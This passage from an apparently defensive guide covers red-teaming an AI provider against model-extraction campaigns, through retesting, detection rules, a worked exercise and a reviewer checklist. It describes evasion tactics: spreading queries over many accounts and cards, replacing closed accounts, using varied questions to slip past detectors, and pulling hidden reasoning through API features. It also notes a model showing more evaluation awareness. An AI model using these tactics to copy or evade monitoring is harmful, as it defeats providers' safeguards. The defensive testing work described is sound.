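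The lead should rank a missing log field together with the repairs that depend on it, because storing a customer number, for example, prevents no exposure by itself. The field will often rank above a better detector because several defences can use it and engineers can't recover data that the provider never stored. One version of Khilar's monitor needs twelve weeks of history. If it relies on the new field, each week's delay in adding the field delays the monitor by a week.

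The effort estimate should include the time needed to run the repair. A detector that adds 20 false alerts a week, at half an hour each, takes up about 65 working days of analysts' time a year, more than three times as long as it took to build in this example.

Some repairs make each answer less useful for training. The lead should compare these by the share of the capability gap they leave open, not by exposure. If the exercise cut off a hospital's access, that finding should go first, whatever its score.

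### Who fixes what

The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI responded to the July campaign by banning or restricting fraudulent accounts, tightening sign-up and infrastructure controls, and expanding its monitoring for related networks. The company also strengthened protection of hidden reasoning across users, workspaces, organisations and model families. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI introduced checks to hold back streamed output that might expose reasoning, and worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that came through their services.

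The same division works for the findings of an exercise:

| Gap | Team | Example of a repair | Closing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The API reveals too much or discards a useful field | API design | Reject reasoning data from another conversation | Try every feature that handles the same data |
| The attacker can easily replace closed accounts | Account sign-up | Limit how many accounts one payment card can open | Open accounts with shared and separate cards, and have colleagues sign up as honest customers |
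| The logs are complete, but no alert follows | Detection | Group accounts by the reseller's customer number | Replay the attack and ordinary traffic |
| The model writes out what it should withhold | Model training | Train it to refuse requests for hidden reasoning | Send new attacks and ordinary requests for explanations |
| The reseller can't identify or cut off a customer | Legal staff and the reseller's account manager | Require both in the contract, with a time limit | Ask the reseller to cut off a test customer on a Saturday evening |

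SCYTHE points out that different kinds of gap also need different budget discussions. A sponsor can give weekend staff new authority at almost no cost, while a year of extra logs needs a storage budget.

Contract changes may have to wait until the reseller's agreement comes up for renewal, and retraining a model for every finding would be impractical. Both kinds of fix need a temporary measure with an end date. A lower limit on the reseller's total traffic could apply until the renewal, and a classifier (a smaller model that screens incoming requests) could run until the next version of the main model is ready.

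### Detection rules as tested code

Version 4 of SCYTHE's framework covers detection-as-code, in which engineers keep detection rules in a shared, version-controlled repository and software tests each new version before releasing it. Simple rules can use Sigma, a common format for matching fields in log records. For example, a Sigma rule could look for many new accounts with the same payment card. A statistical comparison of traffic windows requires an ordinary program, but engineers can test it the same way.

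For extraction, the procedure could be:

1. **Save the attack.** The lead exports the red team's queries with their times, account details and the links between accounts. The file contains no customers' prompts, so the provider can keep it for years.
2. **Choose ordinary traffic.** Engineers sample recent weeks and add customers who resemble attackers, such as an insurer clearing a backlog, a researcher running a benchmark and a company that spreads one job over several API keys.
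3. **Write down the expected results.** For example, the rule must raise an alert within the first 1,500 attack queries and must not flag the insurer.
4. **Run both sets at every change.** This includes changes to the threshold, the embedding model and the format of the logs.
5. **Stop the release if either set fails.** An engineer then corrects the rule, or explains in the record why the expected result was wrong.

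A change in log format can break a detection rule even if nobody edits the rule. For example, if engineers rename the payment field, a rule that links accounts by payment card may find no matches and report no error. Replaying the recorded attack will reveal this only if its queries pass through the current logging software. If the test instead loads a file in the old format, it will pass even though the live rule finds nothing.

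For a large sample of ordinary traffic, the limit on false alarms usually can't be zero. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.3% would raise about three alarms on 1,000 independent windows, with only a 5% chance of raising none. If the limit were seven alarms, such a detector would wrongly fail about 1% of the time. Engineers can still demand zero alarms on a short list of customers, such as hospitals. They should also hold constant any random choices the detector makes, so that the same version always gets the same result.

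Ordinary traffic goes out of date, so engineers should replace the sample about once a month, after legal staff have approved its use. They should add new recordings to the attack set without removing old ones. Because engineers can see these recordings, they may gradually fit the rules to them, so the red team should keep a few recordings to itself for occasional tests.

A replay can't test whether the model itself resists extraction, because the model has to generate new answers for that. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), an article in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and retry them whenever they update their safeguards. According to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI turns the attacks it catches into regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned,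 and also uses them to train the model. If the same attacks are used for both, passing the test may show only that the model has learned to recognise them.

OpenAI's work on prompt injection has the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker, GPT-Red, whose attacks OpenAI has used in training every release since GPT-5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those releases, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had trained against that attacker, so an unfamiliar one might succeed more often. OpenAI also checked whether the training had made its models refuse more legitimate requests, and found no change. A provider that trains its model to resist extraction should likewise check whether the model refuses more customers who simply want an explanation.

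### When to test again

A yearly exercise is too infrequent for a service that changes every few weeks. The recorded attacks can run automatically, and certain events should trigger a further test with live accounts.

A new model should go through the test before its release, because MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day. A provider also can't assume that the new model is at least as safe as the old one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse. The card also says that OpenAI had strengthened the models' protections against unauthorised distillation.

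Engineers should ask whether a new API feature stores, returns or transforms anything the provider tries to hide. If it does, the red team should try to get that information through the feature before customers can use it.

When another company discloses a campaign, the threat intelligence analyst should compare it with the emulation plan within a week or two. Any behaviour missing from the plan needs a test. Behaviours already in the plan need to be retested only if the scale is very different.

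A provider may also have reason to retest when a competitor strengthens its defences. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports anonymous claims that the two laboratories turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had tightened its controls and they considered OpenAI's API defences looser. Nobody has published technical evidence for this, but attackers who want a strong model have an obvious reason to look for the easiest one to copy. Repeating the two simplest attempts takes little work, so a provider can do it even on weak evidence.

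Changes inside the company can also require new tests. A new reseller needs its own, and a new weekend rota is a good reason to check that someone on duty can still suspend an account.

### OpenAI's November 2026 tests

The closest public example of testing, fixing and retesting is OpenAI's account, published on 20 November 2026, three days after the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI used the automated attacks on hidden reasoning described earlier. *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that the results combine all six attacker models. According to 日本時事新聞, the attackers adapted to the target's replies and saw only what an outside user would see.

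| Reasoning sought | Average success, GPT-6 Astra with original safeguards | Average success, GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards | Average attempts per success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier prompt | 54.0% | 0.2% | About 2, then 500 |
| From the current prompt | 22.9% | 0.9% | About 4, then 111 |

The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is a factor of 270, but an attacker who can choose between the two methods would now seek reasoning from the current prompt. The best average available to the attacker therefore fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, a factor of 60. That is still a large improvement, but a retest should include the attacker's alternatives to avoid overstating it.

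Between the two versions, OpenAI trained the model on past successful attacks and extended its output classifiers to inspect the values that the model passes to outside tools as well as its answers. In September, according to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI still needed further checks against attacks through tool output, so the classifier change may close part of a gap that the company already knew about. The API also now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards any reasoning that follows an edited message.

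OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. OKDiario reports that the company is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the tests on that older model before and after the update would show how much those safeguards contribute without a change of model. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. If it protects its reasoning more carefully during a test, the published rates could understate those in real attacks, although there is no direct evidence that this happened.

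The Japanese newspaper points out that OpenAI did not say how many legitimate requests were blocked by mistake. Some honest developers will notice the change because their software shortens or edits earlier messages. The model then has to reason again, which costs more, takes longer and can produce worse answers. When Anthropic introduced similar defences in October, it put its rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1%. It acknowledged that some developers had to change their software and that it charges for blocked requests.

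The tests cover only the extraction of hidden reasoning, so an attacker could still train a student model on final answers and the summaries that users see. OpenAI compared two students on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. At the largest computing budget, the student trained on summaries scored 26.2% and the other scored 36.0%. At a much smaller budget, the student trained on summaries did better, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. Even with a perfect defence of hidden reasoning, the provider would therefore still need to run its other extraction tests.

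### How repairs fail

Teams often close a finding's ticket in the company's task tracker when an engineer releases the repair. But the new rule may be running on the provider's own service and not on the copy of the model that a reseller hosts. SCYTHE's 2021 framework listed retesting separately from tracking action items. The tracker should likewise have separate "repaired" and "closed" statuses, and only the exercise lead should be able to mark a finding "closed", after the closing test.

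A retest can also be too narrow. OpenAI's repairs in August stopped the academics' attacks on hidden reasoning described earlier. But Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that, according to the security firm Xint, the repairs did not cover another API feature that handled the same reasoning. OpenAI fixed that flaw on 23 October. Until then, a retest that only repeated the academics' attacks would have passed. Before choosing the closing test, the API engineers should list every feature through which the protected information passes, and the red team should test each one.

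Some gaps will stay open because the repair costs too much or would harm too many customers. Leaving them open can be sensible, but the reasons can stop applying without anyone noticing. Suppose a reseller has only 40 customers in March, and a sponsor accepts that the provider can't separate them. By October the reseller has 4,000 customers, and the provider is still relying on the March decision. The record should name the person who accepted the risk and give the estimated exposure, the reason and an expiry date no more than six months away. It should also state what would trigger an earlier review, such as the reseller passing 200 customers. On the expiry date, the tracker should reopen the finding automatically, and the sponsor should have to review the current numbers before accepting the risk again.

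## A worked exercise and how far its results can be trusted

This section uses an invented exercise with numbers simple enough to check by hand. Its retest looks like a clear success, which makes it useful for examining how much such a success proves.

### The first run

A provider sells access to a general-purpose model and allows each account 1,000 queries a day. The red team has 40 test accounts. Each one sends 150 variations of a maths prompt every day for ten days, so the query budget is 40 × 150 × 10, or 60,000. The model answers every query.

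The limit never triggers, because each account uses only 15% of its allowance. The provider also has a window detector, which groups queries from all recently opened accounts into one traffic window every three days. It raises an alert at the end of day 3, when the red team has 18,000 answers. An analyst judges the alert genuine and passes the case to the account abuse team, which closes 25 accounts at the end of day 4. By then the red team has 24,000 answers.

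Those 25 accounts shared three payment cards. The other 15 each had a card of their own, so nobody connected them with the campaign. Together, these 15 sent 2,250 queries a day for the remaining six days and collected 13,500 more answers. This brought the total to 37,500 answers, or 62.5% of the planned number.

### Findings and repairs

To see which failure mattered most, the exercise lead can recalculate the run with different parts of the defence improved:

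| Change to the first run | Answers collected | Answers prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,500 | – |
| The alert comes a day earlier | 33,750 | 3,750 |
| The account abuse team acts on the day of the alert | 33,750 | 3,750 |
| The team closes all 40 accounts at the end of day 4 | 24,000 | 13,500 |
| The alert comes a day earlier and the team closes all 40 accounts | 18,000 | 19,500 |

Missing 15 accounts gave the attacker more than three times as many extra answers as a day's delay did. If the team could find every account, each day saved would prevent 6,000 answers instead of 3,750.

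The lead records four findings. The account limit doesn't restrain a campaign spread over many accounts. The detector can't raise an alert until its three-day window is full. The account abuse team takes a day to act because it doesn't work evenings. And the provider links accounts only by payment card.

Lowering the limit would be a poor fix. It would have to be below 150 queries a day to affect this campaign, which would interrupt many honest customers. Even Alibaba's accounts averaged fewer queries than the original limit of 1,000 on the busiest day of their campaign.

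The engineers instead start linking accounts by the wording of their prompts as well as by payment card, and the detector now scores each linked group every night. This deals with both the three-day wait and the 15 missed accounts. Evening cover for the account abuse team has to wait for next year's budget.

In the retest, the red team repeats the attack from 40 new accounts. The detector raises an alert at the end of day 1, and the account abuse team closes all 40 accounts at the end of day 2. By then the red team has collected 12,000 answers, which is 20% of the number planned and 68% fewer than in the first run. Half of those answers arrived after the alert, so the finding about evening cover stays open.

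Linking would also let the provider apply the limit of 1,000 queries a day to the whole group, so the 40 accounts would have collected at most 1,000 answers on day 2 instead of 6,000. Before adopting this limit, the provider would have to check how many honest companies run several accounts with similar prompts. The retest should report the same check for account closures, since a provider could also reach 12,000 answers by closing every account opened that month.

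### What the attacker could do with 12,000 answers

The exercise has not shown that a student model trained on 12,000 answers would be much weaker than one trained on 37,500. In MEA-Bench, students trained on 100 answers did about as well as students trained on 10,000, although the training settings may partly explain that.

An attacker's questions and training method can matter more than the number of answers they collect. Liu and colleagues tested two attacks with 1,000 queries each, using a Qwen model as the student. QEDKS, which expands a few seed questions, reached an average accuracy of 63.34%, while SeqKD, which uses a fixed pool, reached 57.62%. Counting answers would not have revealed this difference of almost six points. QEDKS also used a learning rate ten times higher and trained on its answers twice instead of once, so the questions alone may not explain its lead. With the Llama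 models, SeqKD was two points ahead.

The order of the queries matters too. The red team here asked only about maths. A real attacker might plan to send 12,000 queries on each of five skills, one skill after another. Closing the accounts after 12,000 answers would then keep the attacker from collecting any answers on the last four skills, but it would already have all the answers it planned to collect on the first.

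The red team has to train student models to find out what the repair achieved. It doesn't need new queries, because the first 12,000 answers from the first run can stand in for the retest. It should train one student on those answers, another on all 37,500, and one on free data for each of those two sizes. Using three random seeds for each student requires twelve training runs.

Suppose that the untrained student scores 50 on a maths test, the target model scores 80, and free data brings the student to 53 at either size. The student trained on 37,500 answers scores 62, so access to the target closed 30% of the capability gap beyond what free data could do. Two very different results are possible for the smaller set:

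- If the student trained on 12,000 answers scores 61, it closed 27% of the gap. The repair removed two-thirds of the answers and almost none of the benefit.
- If it scores 55, it closed 7%, and the repair protected most of what the provider wanted to protect.

In the first case the provider would need to stop the campaign much earlier, and training on the first 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 answers would help it decide how much earlier. The red team should also adjust the training settings for each set of answers, as a real attacker would.

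### What changes with thousands of accounts

The retest shows only that the repaired defences stopped the red team after 12,000 answers when it sent variations of one prompt from 40 accounts and had no spare accounts. The sponsor will want to know whether the defences would also stop a campaign like those AI companies have disclosed.

Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the campaigns it reported in February, 600 times as many as in this exercise. If linking missed only 1% of accounts at that scale, the remaining 240, at 150 queries a day each, would collect 36,000 answers daily, three times what the red team collected in the entire retest.

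Manual review also becomes a bottleneck. An analyst can look through 40 accounts in an afternoon, but 24,000 accounts would take 400 hours at one minute each, so the provider would have to close most of them automatically. The exercise didn't test automatic closure or measure how many honest customers it would affect.

The red team also gave up when it lost its accounts, whereas the proxy networks that Anthropic describes replace them. If the attacker in the retest had opened 40 new accounts after each closure, and the blue team had taken two days to close each group, the attacker would have collected all 60,000 answers with five groups. The repair would then have raised the number of accounts the attacker needed from 40 to 200. That increase would hinder an attacker who finds accounts hard to obtain, but would do little against a proxy network that already runs thousands.

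Finally, 150 queries a day is a lot for one account. In OpenAI's July spike, the average user sent about two extraction requests a day. At that rate, the red team's 40 accounts would have sent 80 queries a day instead of 6,000, and the detector would have had much less data. Sending 6,000 queries a day would have taken 3,000 accounts.

Small campaigns are harder to detect, so the detector may do better against a large campaign than it did in the exercise. However, the blue team would probably stop a large one less completely than the exercise suggests.

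### Defenders who knew the attack was coming

The blue team knew the red team would attack during these ten days. This shouldn't have affected the time to the alert, provided nobody changed the detector's settings for the exercise, but it probably shortened the time from the alert to the closures.

In the retest, the red team collected 6,000 answers before the alert and 6,000 for each day after it. If the defenders take three days to act on an ordinary alert over a long weekend, an attacker could collect 24,000 answers instead of 12,000. The lead can easily check this by looking up how long the defenders took to act on their last 20 or 30 ordinary alerts, and recalculating the result with the typical delay and the longest one.

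The federal organisation that CISA tested in 2023 shows how large the difference can be. Five months into the covert phase, the organisation's security operations centre had not asked CISA whether any suspicious activity was part of the test, and did not appear to be investigating. CISA had also told its contacts at the organisation about the unpatched web server soon after breaking into it, but the organisation still took more than two weeks to install the available patch.

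A short covert run would be the best check on how staff respond. The lead could tell the blue team that the red team will repeat the attack once in the next three months, without giving a date. Staff can't stay especially alert for that long, so the run would come close to ordinary conditions.

### Attacks chosen because they were known

The red team chose variations of one prompt because providers had already caught and publicly described that attack, so everyone knew roughly what to look for.

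The retest was even easier to pass, because the red team reused the prompt that the engineers had built their repair around. A repair that fails such a test is useless, but passing it is little evidence that the repair would stop other attacks.

Varied, natural-looking questions could defeat both parts of the repair at once. Accounts that share little wording would be hard to link this way, and the detectors in MEA-Bench largely missed such questions. In the worst case, no alert is triggered and the attacker collects all 60,000 answers. The provider should run this variant of the exercise before telling anyone that it has reduced its exposure by 68%.

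Someone who has not seen the detector or the first run should write the questions for the second run. The lead should keep the failed variants in the final report, because a list of only successful detections does not show the sponsor where the defences stop working.

### Teams that grade their own work

Everyone who took part has a reason to prefer a good result. The engineers built the repair, the blue team wants to look competent, and the sponsor has to justify the cost. Nobody has to lie for this to affect the report, because there are several true ways to describe the same retest:

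- The blue team closed 100% of the attacker's accounts.
- The provider prevented 80% of the planned extraction.
- The repair reduced exposure by 68%.
- The attacker collected 12,000 answers in two days without interruption.

The second description is the least informative, because the red team decided how long the plan would be. If the plan had lasted 20 days, the same 12,000 answers would have been 10% of it, and the provider could have claimed to have prevented 90%. The first run would also have looked better, at 50% of the plan instead of 62.5%, even though the attacker would have collected 60,000 answers instead of 37,500. The report should give the number of answers first and any percentage after it.

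Teams can also leave out evidence without meaning to. In CISA's assessment, the organisation's own report on the intrusion listed the vulnerable servers and described how the red team first got in, but it did not adequately cover how the red team had spread and kept its access. It also omitted an administrator's investigation of suspicious activity on neighbouring systems. Someone who read only that report would have greatly underestimated the problem.

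The lead can reduce this risk by giving the scoring to someone who neither built the defences nor carried out the attack. That person needs the red team's log, the provider's log and the criteria sheet that the sponsor approved beforehand. An internal auditor who can read a query log would do. An outside reviewer is better if the company plans to cite the result publicly or use it to reassure customers.

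### When no attack succeeds

Suppose that the red team also makes 100 attempts to obtain the model's hidden reasoning, and every attempt fails. The true success rate could still be well above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295, or about 3%

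If the true rate were higher than this, the red team would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The result is close to 3/*n*, the same rule of thumb as for false alarms, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, recommends it for samples of more than 30. For smaller ones, the exact formula is safer:

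| Independent attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A success rate of 3% would be serious, because an attacker who automated the attack and made 10,000 attempts would expect about 300 successes. Some decisions need more than 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, another medical paper, presents a formula that works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, 100 failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate as high as about 4.5%.

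The same guide to side effects includes a question about how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and a red team should likewise ask how thoroughly it looked for successful attacks. Software that counts only exact copies of the hidden reasoning as successes may miss a close paraphrase or a translation that would be just as useful for training.

The first row of the table applies to the retest. The red team sent thousands of queries, but they were all part of one campaign, which the blue team stopped. Defences that stop only 5% of such campaigns this quickly would still do this well in one test out of twenty. The lead can get a better estimate of the detector's performance by inserting the recorded attack into 30 different weeks of past traffic, but this can't show how the account abuse team would have reacted in those weeks.

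Small samples can also make a defence look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues tried their probe questions on three extracted students and four unrelated models. The student scored higher in only two of the 12 possible pairings of a student with an unrelated model, compared with the six expected by chance. Random scores would do at least this badly about 11% of the time, so the test is too small to show that the probes are worse than chance, though it gives no reason to trust them either.

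### Attempts that depend on each other

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true in an exercise. If the red team's 100 attempts consist of ten ideas, each worded in ten slightly different ways, the wordings of one idea will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the 100 attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the highest plausible success rate for a new idea is 26% instead of 3%.

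Published results have the same problem. The window test caught all 20 windows of QEDKS queries in MEA-Bench, but the attack had generated all 1,000 queries in those windows from three seed questions. Three different seed questions might have produced traffic that was harder to recognise, so the result doesn't establish a detection rate above 86%, as it seems to.

The 40 accounts in the retest aren't independent either. One red team set them all up in the same week and gave them the same prompt, so whatever revealed one was likely to reveal the rest. Finding all 40 therefore doesn't support the conclusion it would normally suggest, that linking misses no more than about 7% of accounts.

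An adaptive attacker's chance of success also changes as the attacker learns. Anthropic says that a hacking group with suspected Russian links built a system that detected when security software had flagged its malware and rewrote the code until it escaped detection again. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) includes this among the misuses of Claude that the company disrupted. A defender who had counted the first 50 failures would have been wrong to infer from them that the next attempt would probably fail too. CISA's red team also adapted when it saw administrators examining one of its programs, and reinstalled the program under a different path with a new relay server.

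For this kind of attacker, a single success rate means little. Readers learn more from how many different approaches the attacker tried, how long they had, what they could see of the defences, and how many attempts they needed before the first success. Readers can judge a claim such as "Six people tried eleven approaches over two weeks and none worked." The provider could get evidence that is closer to independent by giving the same task to several red teams that don't talk to each other. Three teams are still a small sample, but they are less likely to all miss the same weakness than one team that tries three times.

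### A checklist for an outside reviewer

The reviewer might be an auditor, a large customer or an insurer. The checklist below follows from the weaknesses described in this section, and nobody has tested it on a real exercise. The reviewer should ask for the query logs first, because without them nobody can check the exposure figure. Most of the other problems limit what the provider can claim but don't make the exercise worthless.

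| Ask for | Answers that should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| The red team's query log and the provider's own records, so that the reviewer can trace ten queries of their choice | The provider offers only a summary, or the two totals differ and nobody can explain why |
| The criteria sheet and the date on which the sponsor approved it | The sponsor approved or changed it after seeing results, or the report gives exposure only as a percentage of the plan |
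| The number of accounts, their daily queries and the details they shared | The accounts were few, busy and nearly identical, or the red team had none in reserve |
| What the blue team knew beforehand, and its response times for recent ordinary alerts | The team knew the exact dates, and nobody has compared its speed with that of a normal week |
| The history of the detector's settings | Engineers made the detector more sensitive for the exercise and reversed the change afterwards |
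| Every attack the red team tried, including those that raised no alert | The report lists only detected attacks, or the red team chose only attacks that the detector had caught before |
| The queries used in the retest | They repeat the wording that engineers studied while making the repair |
| False alarms and wrongly restricted customers, in the retest as well as the first run | Nobody counted them, or the ordinary traffic contained no researchers or heavy users |
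| Scores for student models, including students trained on free data | The provider claims that the student would be weaker but has only counted answers, or it trained each student once |
| The number of attempts and of different approaches, with the best result for the attacker | The report gives only an average, or treats a hundred rewordings as a hundred independent tests |
| The name and job of the person who scored the exercise | That person built the detector, ran the attack or needs a good result for a budget request |
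| The list of findings that are still open | There are none, or the provider closed them without a retest |
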